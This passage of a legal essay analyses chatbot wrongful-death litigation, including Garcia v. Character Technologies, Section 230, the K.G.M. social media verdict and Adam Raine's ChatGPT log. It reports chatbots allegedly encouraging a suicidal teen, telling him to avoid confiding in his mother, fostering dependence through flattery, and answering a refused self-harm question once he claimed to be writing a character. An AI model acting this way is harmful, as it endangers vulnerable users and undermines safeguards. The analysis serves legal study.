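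She applied the same distinction and held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia had complained about the app's design, including the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms, and the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content. She had also complained about its content, including the characters' sexual conversations with her son and their remarks about suicide.

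Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". That is a but-for claim, and it is doubtful for some of the defects on her list. The app was rated for ages 12 and up at the time, and Garcia's son was 14, so an age check that enforced the rating would have let him in. Garcia would have had to show that a safe design also needed a higher minimum age or a restricted version for teenagers. The characters' mannerisms, such as typing "Uhm", were another alleged defect, but a character without them could still have told him that it loved him.

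On negligence, the company argued that it had no special relationship with the boy and therefore no duty to protect him. Garcia conceded that it never had physical custody of him, and Conway found no authority for Garcia's theory that control over the app was enough. But Florida also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others. Conway held that, on the facts alleged, releasing Character.AI had created such a risk and the defendants were in a position to control it. Establishing this duty only slightly helps a family prove causation. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), which Conway relied on, the Florida Supreme Court explained that duty concerns a general zone of risk, while legal cause concerns the specific injury that occurred.

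Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective, causing the harm. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing hardware without which the app could not have existed. Conway found those allegations sufficient, as well as a separate claim that Google had knowingly aided its partner's wrongdoing.

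Goldman fears that this reasoning would make anyone who supplies a model strictly liable for whatever other companies build with it. The risk is real but smaller than he suggests, because the family must still trace the harm to the component or to its integration. If the defect was the characters' human-like manner, Garcia would have had to show that it came at least partly from what Google supplied, not just from Character Technologies' later training or a particular character's description.

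### What the order left open

Conway only declined to hold that the chatbot's outputs were speech. *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), from Garcia's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, overstates that ruling when it says the outputs "are not protected speech". Conway could have changed her mind at summary judgment, and her order binds no other court.

Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal the order immediately, and FIRE, a free-speech group, supported the request (*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*). The case settled before any higher court reviewed the order.

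The order also left causation untested, and facts in Garcia's own complaint could have supported a defence. Her son's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, blamed social media for his troubles. Five days before he died, his parents confiscated his phone, but he found it. Garcia alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers, and Conway accepted this as enough for a failure-to-warn claim. At trial, the company could have argued that, because he found the confiscated phone, he would also have found a way to use the app against her wishes.

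### The best case for calling it a product

Strict liability developed for goods that one company makes in large numbers and sells to people who cannot inspect them. When California's Supreme Court adopted it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case about a home workshop tool, it reasoned that the cost of injuries should fall on the manufacturer rather than on customers who are powerless to protect themselves. ChatGPT fits that reasoning well. OpenAI trains a model and offers it to millions of people who can't see how it works. OpenAI can also correct a fault for every user at once, which the maker of a power tool can't do.

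A service such as psychotherapy differs from a product because a therapist decides how to treat each patient individually. ChatGPT's replies also vary between users, but a given version of the model generates them all from the same weights. A user's family can therefore challenge a decision that OpenAI made before the user opened the app.

The question is not as close to settled as lawyers have begun to suggest. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* uses *Garcia* as its example, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) cites the order as confirmation that courts are extending a design-centred analysis to AI. But in *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law. A California judge decided in 2023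 that social media platforms were not products either, as Calvert mentions, though she let a negligence claim continue. The European Union has avoided the argument by including software in its legal definition of a product.

Losing the product label would hurt the families less than losing the speech argument, because their negligence claims would remain.

### The best case for calling it speech

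The strongest precedent for the companies is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked. They said they had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, which misled them about which species were safe. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled for the publisher. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product, and that a publisher has no duty to check whether its authors are right. The plaintiffs lost without a trial, even though their claim that the book led them to eat the mushrooms was a far simpler causal claim than the one in any suicide case.

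*Winter* also contains a passage that helps the families. To explain why other courts treated aeronautical charts as products, the judges compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use without caring about anyone's ideas. They added that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result for which it was designed. People can use a chatbot like a chart, such as when they ask for a drug's maximum dose, or more like a book, such as when they discuss whether life has meaning. Most of the suicide cases involve a good deal of the second kind of use.

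The companies can also rely on the rights of listeners, which do not depend on finding a human speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The justices relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign government had any right to send the mail. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls Conway's ruling misguided, and FIRE argues in its brief that she broke with a long tradition of protecting new media.

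Goldman supports the companies on most points but admits being uncomfortable with the listeners' rights argument when the listener was allegedly addicted to the chatbot's output and used it to harm himself. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the plaintiffs' lawyer Matthew Bergman finds it repugnant to suggest that a child has a constitutional right to "sexual grooming by a mechanistic predator".

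The better reason to worry about liability is its effect on other users. A company that expects to pay for rare tragedies will make its chatbot refuse whole subjects. A novelist writing a death scene or a father trying to understand his son's suicide might get a hotline number instead of an answer. Character Technologies told the court that a victory for Garcia would chill the entire industry. TechFreedom complains in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) that headlines about teenage suicides dominate public discussion of what chatbots write. The chilling argument is much stronger against a claim that the chatbot should never have discussed death than against a claim that it should have stopped encouraging one particular user.

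If a court treats the replies as fully protected speech, a family might have to satisfy the incitement test from *Brandenburg*. A chatbot's last message before a death might be close enough in time to count as imminent. But nobody at the company intended the death, and Minnesota's highest court did not regard suicide as lawless action, because it is not a crime there. In the federal suit over the Florida State University shooting, a widow told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Murder is plainly lawless, but she would have the same difficulty proving intent.

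The test also does not measure factual causation, because it depends on how likely the words were, when spoken, to produce the act, rather than on whether they did. A family could prove that a reply caused a suicide and still fail the test because such a reply would seldom have that effect.

Even so, calling the output speech does not make the company immune, because courts regularly award damages for speech in defamation and fraud cases. On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim over false statements by Google's Bard chatbot. She thought the case might raise novel issues later but decided the motion on ordinary defamation principles (Claims Journal, 2026). Goldman is probably right that a chatbot's replies are speech, but the families' case can survive that conclusion if the courts recognise a kind of harmful speech for which negligence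 is enough for liability.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. Under its key sentence, the provider of an online service cannot be treated as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information.

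That definition is the main reason to think a chatbot's replies fall outside Section 230. When ChatGPT answers a question, no other person has written the answer. According to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law as a congressman, agrees that it does not cover AI output. GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing. In a 2008 case against Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses its protection when it materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* argued in February 2026 that a chatbot's false statements go well beyond material contribution.

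On the other side, a company can argue that the user and the training data supply the substance and the model is a neutral tool for rearranging it. Lawfare, discussing Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, finds this plausible when a chatbot merely restates a question or displays other people's reporting, but weaker once it writes its own answer. The lawyer Jess Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify holding a company liable if it took reasonable precautions and the user deliberately got around them. Her point is fair and may matter to fault and causation, but it fits Section 230 less well, because a company that created the text jointly with the user is still responsible for it "in part".

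Recent rulings have mostly gone against the companies. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), a federal court in California declined to decide at an early stage whether Meta's generative AI had contributed so much to advertisements that Section 230 did not apply. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) contrasts *Bouck* with a 2024 ruling that a website keeps its protection when it uses AI only to moderate content. *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), from Munger, Tolles & Olson, one of the firms that defended *Garcia*, also describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 to generative AI at the dismissal stage. Techdirt reported that a Munich court has held that Google's AI search summaries are Google's own content.

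In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that websites will now have to fight long and costly lawsuits. If Google raised the defence in *Gavalas* and lost, it would probably have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial on causation, before an appeals court considered the defence.

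Chatbot companies have a reason not to invoke Section 230. OpenAI would have to argue that someone else supplied the text, which is hard to reconcile with any claim that the text is OpenAI's own expression. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* adds that raising the defence could lead a judge to rule that AI output is not speech, in which case the company would also lose First Amendment protection. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false story about embezzlement, the company did not raise Section 230 and won under ordinary defamation law.

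Congress could settle both questions. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue their developers in federal court.

### Sorting design from content

One way to apply Conway's distinction is to ask whether an engineer could build the family's proposed safer version without deciding what the chatbot may write.

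| What the family blames | Safer version | Does it control what the chatbot writes? |
|---|---|---|
| Long sessions | Forced breaks or a daily limit | No |
| No cut-off | End the conversation when a user seems to be in danger | It only stops the writing, but the user's words trigger it |
| Memory | Turn it off, or store less | Not if it is off; yes if software picks which thoughts to keep |
| Persona | Fewer human mannerisms, more reminders that it is a program | Partly |
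| Flattery | Train the model to agree less | Yes, though it need not ban any subject |
| One sentence | Block it | Yes |

A session limit is clearly a design feature, but its absence may be hard to connect with a death. A user who had to stop at midnight could have resumed the conversation the next morning. The family would need evidence that the length itself did harm, perhaps because the safeguards weakened as the conversation went on or because the user stopped sleeping. If a user wavered and a single reply urged him on, the causal evidence may be excellent, but the complaint is about the chatbot's words rather than its design.

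Cutting off the conversation is probably the families' best choice. It still lets the chatbot discuss suicide with everyone else, and a jury can easily imagine it. Families must still prove that the user would have lived if the conversation had ended, and the company will suggest that cutting off a lonely person might have made things worse.

The distinction between product and speech fails for flattery. The states suing OpenAI describe sycophancy and imitated emotion as ways of manipulating users into dependence, according to Bernard and Hendrix, which makes them sound like product features. A company does produce flattery through training, before any conversation begins. But people can observe flattery only in what the chatbot writes, and to measure it they must judge whether the chatbot should have agreed. The same defect may lead a model to praise a poem too warmly or to accept a user's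 reasons for dying, and only the ideas in the conversation make the second response dangerous.

The last exchange in *Garcia* shows the same problem. The boy asked what would happen if he came home right away, and the character begged him to. That reply would be innocent in almost any other conversation. If it encouraged him to die, it was because a character he loved had spent months telling him that they would be together. The reply's effect depended on the persona, and the reply is also part of the evidence of what the persona did. Goldman concludes from this sort of overlap that the distinction is illusory, since one cannot discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does.

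He overstates the point, because session limits and age checks can be described without reference to any idea. He also claims that an app cannot be defective for lacking age checks because the government may not require them. That claim has been weaker since June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify users' ages. But he is right about flattery and persona, which are central to many of the suits. The approach in *Claiborne* would require jurors to hold the ideas constant and vary only the design, which they cannot do when a safer design changes the words themselves.

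Judges can partly solve this problem by letting jurors read the conversation as evidence of how the design worked while telling them not to award damages for the ideas in it. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that a California judge took a related approach to experts in the social media litigation, holding that Section 230 does not apply as long as the plaintiffs avoid blaming the companies for allowing harmful posts to exist. Jurors may find the instruction about damages hard to follow after reading months of messages. A verdict form that asks them to name the defective feature and say whether it caused the death would at least let an appeals court see whether they had blamed the design or the ideas.

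## How social media trials proved causation

In March 2026, the first American jury to decide a social media addiction case found that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman's mental health. No other verdict has addressed a causal question so similar to the one in the chatbot suits. Jurors had to decide whether software had made life worse for someone who had many other troubles, without blaming the companies for what other people had posted.

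### Looking for a feature to blame

The legal route to that verdict began with a 2017 car crash in Wisconsin that killed three young men. Their car left the road at more than 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed his speed over a photo or video. Parents of two of them alleged that many users expected the app to reward them for recording a speed above 100, and that Snap knew this. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because Snap could have made the app safer without changing anything its users posted.

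The court did not decide whether the speed filter caused the crash, but the parents' theory was easy to follow. They argued that the filter gave a driver a reason to speed, and a jury could imagine the same app without it.

Addiction is harder to trace to one feature. By 2023 two judges in California were managing large groups of suits against Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court held that the platforms were not products, but she let the plaintiffs sue in negligence, even over "infinite scroll", a feed with no end. A month later Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases, considered each alleged defect separately. She let the plaintiffs sue over weak age checks, poor parental controls and filters that alter a user's appearance, but held that Section 230 barred design claims about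 endless feeds and the lack of default time limits.

Her approach changes the causal question as well as the list of claims. If the endless feed cannot be a basis for liability, jurors have to ask whether the child would have been any better off on a platform that kept the feed but checked ages properly.

Plaintiffs have lost when they could not describe the defect separately from the content. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), parents whose sons had died attempting a dangerous online challenge alleged that TikTok's and YouTube's reporting tools were defective because the companies left harmful videos up after people reported them. A federal court in California dismissed the complaint. A better tool would have protected children only by getting the videos removed, so the parents were objecting to the companies' decisions about what to publish.

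### Which experts the jury could hear

In the state cases, Kuhl allowed ten of the plaintiffs' eleven experts on general causation to testify. *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs’ Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (Bronstad, 2025) called this a big win for the plaintiffs.

The companies objected mainly that no expert had separated the effect of features from the effect of content. Kara Bagot, a psychiatrist who specialises in adolescent addiction, could not name a study in which two groups saw the same posts but had different features. Kuhl admitted her testimony anyway, holding in *Social Media Cases* (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025) that an expert on general causation need not rule out content as another cause. Kuhl compared the jury's task to that in a suit by a sacked employee who was also going through a divorce, where jurors must work out how much of her depression came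 from losing her job.

Kuhl also reasoned, much less convincingly, that when a study finds harm regardless of what participants viewed, the result tends to implicate the features all users share. A study that finds more depression among heavy users has measured the app and its content together, and if most feeds contain something upsetting, that content could still be causing the harm. The study Bagot could not name would settle the matter.

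Kuhl followed *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024) in deciding how much scientific support an expert needs. In that case, a California appeals court let experts testify that diesel exhaust had caused a man's lymphoma, although no study had reached that conclusion. The judges thought the first victims of a new hazard should not be denied a hearing because the research is incomplete. The companies preferred *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023). The expert in that case had relied on one trial of a diabetes drug, although its investigators warned that the result might be a false positive, and had disregarded later human studies that found no such effect.

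Kuhl limited what several experts could say. Bagot could not testify about what the companies intended. Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineer, could tell jurors that features such as notifications encourage excessive use, but not that excessive use makes people ill. A former OpenAI engineer would probably face the same limit, so a family would need a clinician to connect the use to the self-harm.

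Kuhl excluded only one expert, Lotte Rubaek, a Danish psychologist who works mostly on self-harm. Rubaek had treated young people for years and had sat on Meta's advisory board on suicide and self-injury. But she had done no research on the effects of platform features and had not thoroughly reviewed other people's research, and Kuhl found no reliable method behind her view that such features cause self-harm. Treating patients can qualify a psychologist to explain what contributed to one patient's injury, but it is not enough on its own to qualify her to say what a product does to people in general.

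The companies also objected that another expert, Gary Goldfield, had lumped many psychiatric harms together. A federal judge had criticised that approach in litigation over claims that the painkiller acetaminophen caused autism and attention-deficit disorder. Kuhl accepted it because the social media plaintiffs alleged a wide range of distress. A wrongful death suit concerns only one outcome, so OpenAI would have a better argument that evidence about anxiety or loneliness has little bearing on suicide.

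### One woman's history

The plaintiff in the first trial, known as K.G.M., was 20 when she testified. She had started watching YouTube at six and using Instagram at nine, and she said the apps had left her with depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance.

K.G.M. did not need much evidence to get to trial. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), Kuhl denied the companies summary judgment. K.G.M. had testified that infinite scroll harmed her and that YouTube's autoplay contributed to her addiction, and Bagot's report explained how such features could have these effects. ByteDance objected that K.G.M.'s problems began before she joined TikTok. Kuhl answered that a jury could still find that TikTok had added to them.

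The companies also argued that a warning would have made no difference, because neither K.G.M. nor her mother had read the terms of service. Her mother testified that she learned of the dangers from a television programme, years too late, and would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known. The plaintiff's expert on warnings thought they should be large and prominent. Kuhl also left it to the jury to decide whether a warning would have made a difference.

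Snap and TikTok settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google as defendants. K.G.M. told jurors that she had none of the negative feelings associated with her body dysmorphia before she began using social media and filters, according to Fortune (2026). Bagot, who had interviewed her for a few hours, gave the evidence on specific causation. She testified that K.G.M.'s records met the criteria for social media addiction, even though no earlier clinician had made that diagnosis. She did not think family conflict or trouble at school had contributed to the addiction, but she thought they had later interacted with it "like a snowball rolling down a hill", as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Social Media Is Changing Children’s Brains, Expert Testifies in Trial*.

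Meta's lawyers blamed K.G.M.'s home life, citing records of verbal and physical abuse and showing jurors footage of her mother screaming at her. The defence's psychiatrist, Sonia Krishna, had interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and read more than 200 medical records. Luciano-Adams's *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media* (2026) reports that Krishna attributed the disorders to genetics, bullying, learning disabilities and a volatile family, and maintained that K.G.M. would have developed them without social media. Krishna noted that K.G.M.'s grades improved once her school addressed the learning disabilities. This is decent evidence that the disabilities mattered, but it does not exclude Instagram as a further cause.

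The clinicians who treated K.G.M. before the trial had less reason to favour either side. Victoria Burke, who saw her for several months at 13, drew no conclusion about whether social media had directly caused her disorders. Under cross-examination she called it a "contributing factor", according to Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony* (2026). Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026) reported that another therapist never concluded that either platform was a root cause. Thomas Suberman, a psychiatrist who treated her for two and a half years, said in a videotaped deposition that social media was not her main issue but had "played some part", according to California Insider's *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial*.

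Meta argued that this testimony favored the company. It may instead have helped the plaintiff, because under California's substantial-factor test a secondary cause can still count. A Meta spokesperson said in Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History* (2026) that the jury's only task was to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram". But an app can make a girl more anxious even if she would have been anxious without it.

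K.G.M.'s lawyer, Mark Lanier, told the jurors that a cupcake contained very little baking soda, but that the baking soda was still a substantial factor in the baking, as Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*. The comparison slightly favored his client because a cupcake will not rise without baking soda, which means that this small ingredient also passes the but-for test.

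Google relied on its own usage data. Its lawyer said K.G.M. had streamed YouTube videos for an average of about 29 minutes a day over the previous five years, and had watched its short videos for little more than a minute a day. But she was about 15 at the start of that period, and Burke had diagnosed her disorders when she was 13. The low averages are therefore almost no evidence of how much she used YouTube in the years when it was supposed to have harmed her.

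### What the jury decided

In Los Angeles Superior Court's signed *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), jurors answered yes to all seven questions. They found that Meta was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it failed to give an adequate warning, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. They gave the same seven answers in the court's signed *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). The vote was reportedly ten to two, one more than the nine votes the plaintiff needed. The legal website Exlitem incorrectly reported that jurors did not find the design or operation of either platform negligent and held the companies liable only for failing to warn.

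The jurors did not have to say which feature was to blame. According to AEI, Kuhl had instructed them that they could hold a company liable only for the design or operation of its platform, not for allowing or recommending other people's content. The forms refer to "design or operation" as a whole, so nobody outside the jury knows whether the jurors blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications or filters. A chatbot company could learn from the verdict that it can be liable for its design, but not what it would need to change.

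The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70 per cent ($4.2 million) and Google's was 30 per cent ($1.8 million).

The 70 per cent is Meta's share of the responsibility the jurors divided between Meta and YouTube, not the proportion of K.G.M.'s troubles that came from Instagram. The damages form, *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, listed only those two companies, and their shares had to add up to 100. It had no line for her family, her classmates, TikTok or Snap. The jurors may have thought that the two companies caused most of her distress or only a small part of it.

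### The challenge to the verdict, and later cases

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. Meta again blamed content rather than features such as autoplay, according to Claims Journal (2026). The companies also disputed the proof of specific causation, citing a concession by the plaintiff's expert, as Daily Journal's *Meta, Google challenge landmark addiction verdict, seek new trial* reported.

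On June 9, 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared", according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*. She also found that the jury had enough evidence that Meta had never adequately warned young users, according to a passage the plaintiff's lawyers quote in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).

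A finding of substantial evidence means that reasonable jurors could have believed the plaintiff's account, whether or not the judge did. Both companies said they would appeal, and no appeals court is known to have ruled. The companies have a better chance on the law than on the facts, because appeals judges rarely overturn a jury's decision about which psychiatrist to believe, but they can decide for themselves whether Section 230 or the First Amendment allows a company to be held liable for an endless feed.

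In April, Kuhl ruled in a later case that the companies could tell jurors about other possible causes of the plaintiff's distress, even one as sensitive as sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Daily Journal's *Judge narrows expert testimony ahead of second social media bellwether trial* (2026) reports that, before a second Los Angeles trial planned for July, she barred part of an expert report that Snap had disclosed too late for the plaintiff to answer, but allowed newly produced data from the user's account. Chatbot companies will also hold most of the technical data, so when they hand it over could determine which analyses a jury hears.

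The first federal test case came from a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, which sued the platforms over harm to the district. Judge Gonzalez Rogers denied the companies summary judgment. She also excluded three opinions from two defence experts, so the companies could not present expert testimony that social media does not harm children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). The parties resolved the case days before its June trial date, according to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP. A trial of the states' claims against Meta was due to begin on August 6, but Meta and the states settled that month. A later court can learn nothing about causation from either outcome, since companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial.

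### The Molly Russell inquest

A British coroner had already linked online content to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who died in November 2017. Of about 16,300 posts she saved, liked or shared on Instagram in her last six months, about 2,100 concerned suicide, self-harm or depression. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". He thought it likely that the material had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

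That phrase resembles California's "more than remote or trivial" and the material contribution that sometimes suffices in English injury cases. The inquest also used the ordinary civil standard of proof. But an inquest establishes who died and how, and a coroner may not word the conclusion so that it appears to decide anyone's civil liability. Walker did not have to decide three questions that a court hearing a negligence claim would have to decide: whether Meta owed Molly a duty of care, whether it had been careless, and whether she would have lived if it had been more careful.

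Walker's finding was also about content, which Kuhl told her jurors to disregard. A family could not have won in her California court by proving what he found. They would have had to show that Instagram's design or operation had harmed Molly, apart from what the posts said.

### From social media to chatbots

Chatbot plaintiffs may avoid that last difficulty, because the company's own model writes the replies. Unless Section 230 or the First Amendment protects those replies, jurors could consider the chatbot's words and its design together. There are also no other users to share the blame. By contrast, people K.G.M. knew had bullied her, and Krishna conceded that the bullying might have harmed her but classed it as content.

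Chatbot cases also have better records. Burke never assessed how long K.G.M. spent on social media each day, and the jury had to reconstruct her childhood from memories, medical notes and averages. A conversation log should leave much less to reconstruct. But Google's 29-minute figure shows that a company can choose a period that makes the exposure look small.

Causation is harder to prove for a death than for a condition such as anxiety, which can worsen by degrees. K.G.M.'s jurors could find that Instagram had made her worse without deciding whether she would otherwise have been well. Jurors who are sure that ChatGPT deepened a man's depression must still decide whether he would have lived without the defect. If his family cannot prove that he would have, they may be left with a claim for his distress before he died. The closest match to K.G.M.'s case is therefore one with a living plaintiff,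 such as the Californian who says that ChatGPT worsened his delusions.

A living plaintiff can also explain what the product did to her. Kuhl relied heavily on K.G.M.'s testimony when she sent the case to trial, and the defence could cross-examine K.G.M. to look for inconsistencies. In a wrongful death case, nobody can ask the user why he believed a reply or whether he had made up his mind before he read it. For his side of the conversation, the jury will have to rely on what he typed and what other people noticed.

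## What the conversation log can show

A conversation log is good evidence of what the chatbot and the user wrote and when, but much weaker evidence of why the user self-harmed. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the two sides agree about many of the messages but draw opposite conclusions from them.

### Two readings of Adam Raine's log

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that their son mentioned suicide 213 times and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025, the month he died.

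In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI claims that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, according to Bloomberg Law. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals" more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). It also relies on his earlier suicidal thoughts and his breach of its terms of use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the original complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats that require more context".

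These numbers can all be true. A reply that names the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline also mentions suicide, so some of the 1,275 mentions may be referrals that OpenAI is counting. More than half of the 377 flags scored 50 per cent or less, and a flag identifies the subject of a message without measuring its effect on anyone. The flags help to show what OpenAI could have known, but they are poor evidence of cause.

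The number of referrals is uncertain. The Washington Post counted 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the family's lawyers, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*. OpenAI may have reached a higher figure by including suggestions that Adam talk to someone he trusted. The public can't check either count against the full transcripts, which OpenAI filed under seal. In December 2025 the company wrote that the family wanted to keep only part of them sealed and that the court would decide.

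The family doesn't deny that ChatGPT urged Adam to get help. Its complaint describes "gentle suggestions to reach out for help, followed by continued engagement", and according to a news report copied in the AI Incident Database, his father saw helpline messages "again and again" in the chat. OpenAI takes the referrals as a sign that Adam would not accept help, while his parents argue that a referral does little good if the chatbot then continues the same conversation. To choose between these readings, a jury would need to know what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had ended the conversation.

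The most important exchange may be from March 27, 2025, fifteen days before Adam's death. After he had a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly told him that it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her about this kind of pain. A few minutes later, he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, though the sign might have led his family to save him.

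His parents would still have to prove that he would otherwise have left the sign, that someone would have understood it, and that they could then have kept him alive. OpenAI notes in its answer that he said people had ignored his pleas for help. The complaint quotes a message in which he said he had tried three days earlier to get his mother to notice an injury, and she had said nothing. But the log contains only his account of that moment, and she may not have seen the injury. The log also shows that in the same conversation, ChatGPT offered to help him work out whom he could safely tell.

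Both sides can use what Adam wrote about his past and his plans. On the day before he died, he told ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11, which supports OpenAI's claim that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT. But that week he had talked of waiting until the first day of school, and in the final conversation ChatGPT referred to August 1 as the date he had chosen. He died on April 11. Because the legal question is whether he would have died at about the same time anyway, the family can argue that something brought his death forward by almost four months. OpenAI's best reply is that the date was never a reliable guide, because by the family's own account he had attempted suicide four times in the three weeks before he died.

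OpenAI's claim that Adam broke its rules also depends on the order of events. In March, ChatGPT resisted one of his questions and gave him crisis resources, then answered after he said he was building a character. OpenAI treats this kind of workaround as misuse, but the complaint alleges that ChatGPT had just offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. The full log should show whether he had used the excuse before ChatGPT suggested it. If he had, the family's argument on this point would be much weaker.

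### A method for testing both readings

An expert should start with a dated timeline that includes events outside the chat and changes to the product. Adam mentioned the deaths of his grandmother and his dog to ChatGPT. The Daily Wire, drawing on New York Times reporting, also lists an illness, a move to online schooling and his departure from a sports team. The complaint alleges that OpenAI loosened its instructions on self-harm on February 12, 2025, and that Adam's use then grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

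That sequence fits the family's theory, but his use might have been rising before February 12, or he might have been using ChatGPT more because he was at home and unhappy. OpenAI's data on other users could help distinguish these explanations. If conversations about self-harm became longer for many users just after the change, one boy's illness could not explain the increase. That would support the link between the alleged defect and the replies, but not between the replies and his death.

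Next, the expert should have every message coded, which means sorted into categories defined in advance. Lawyers naturally pick the worst replies or the kindest ones. Twenty terrible replies may be typical of a log or very rare, and a jury cannot tell which without the total number of replies. At least two people should code the messages separately, without knowing which side is paying them.

The replies that matter most fall into five groups, each of which could have contributed to a death in a different way.

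| What the reply did | How it could have contributed | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied information | It made an attempt possible or more dangerous | The user already knew it or would have found it elsewhere |
| Encouraged suicide | It strengthened his intention or removed a doubt | It echoed a decision he had already made |
| Isolated him | Someone who would have stepped in never found out | He was already hiding his thoughts, or nobody could have stopped him |
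| Delayed help | A chance of rescue passed | He would have refused help, or it would have come too late |
| Urged him to get help | It usually counts against causation, unless it was false or went unnoticed | He ignored it because the chatbot kept talking as before |

Many replies belong in more than one group. When Adam described his suicidal thoughts on March 10, ChatGPT told him that the part of him that hesitated was "worth listening to". The complaint presents the exchange as guidance and encouragement, but a neutral coder might well record that sentence as discouraging suicide.

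The coders can then compare what the user said about his intentions before and after particular replies. This is the most direct way to look for an effect on his state of mind, but a simple count can mislead. Suppose, with invented figures, that whatever the chatbot replies, the user expresses an intention to die in 60 per cent of messages that follow one in which he did so, and in 10 per cent of other messages. A sycophantic chatbot mostly encourages him when he is already talking about dying, so 80 of its 100 encouraging replies follow a message expressing that intention, compared with 20 of its 100 neutral replies. He will then express an intention to die after 50 per cent of the encouraging replies (0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10) and 20 per cent of the neutral ones (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10), even though the replies had no effect.

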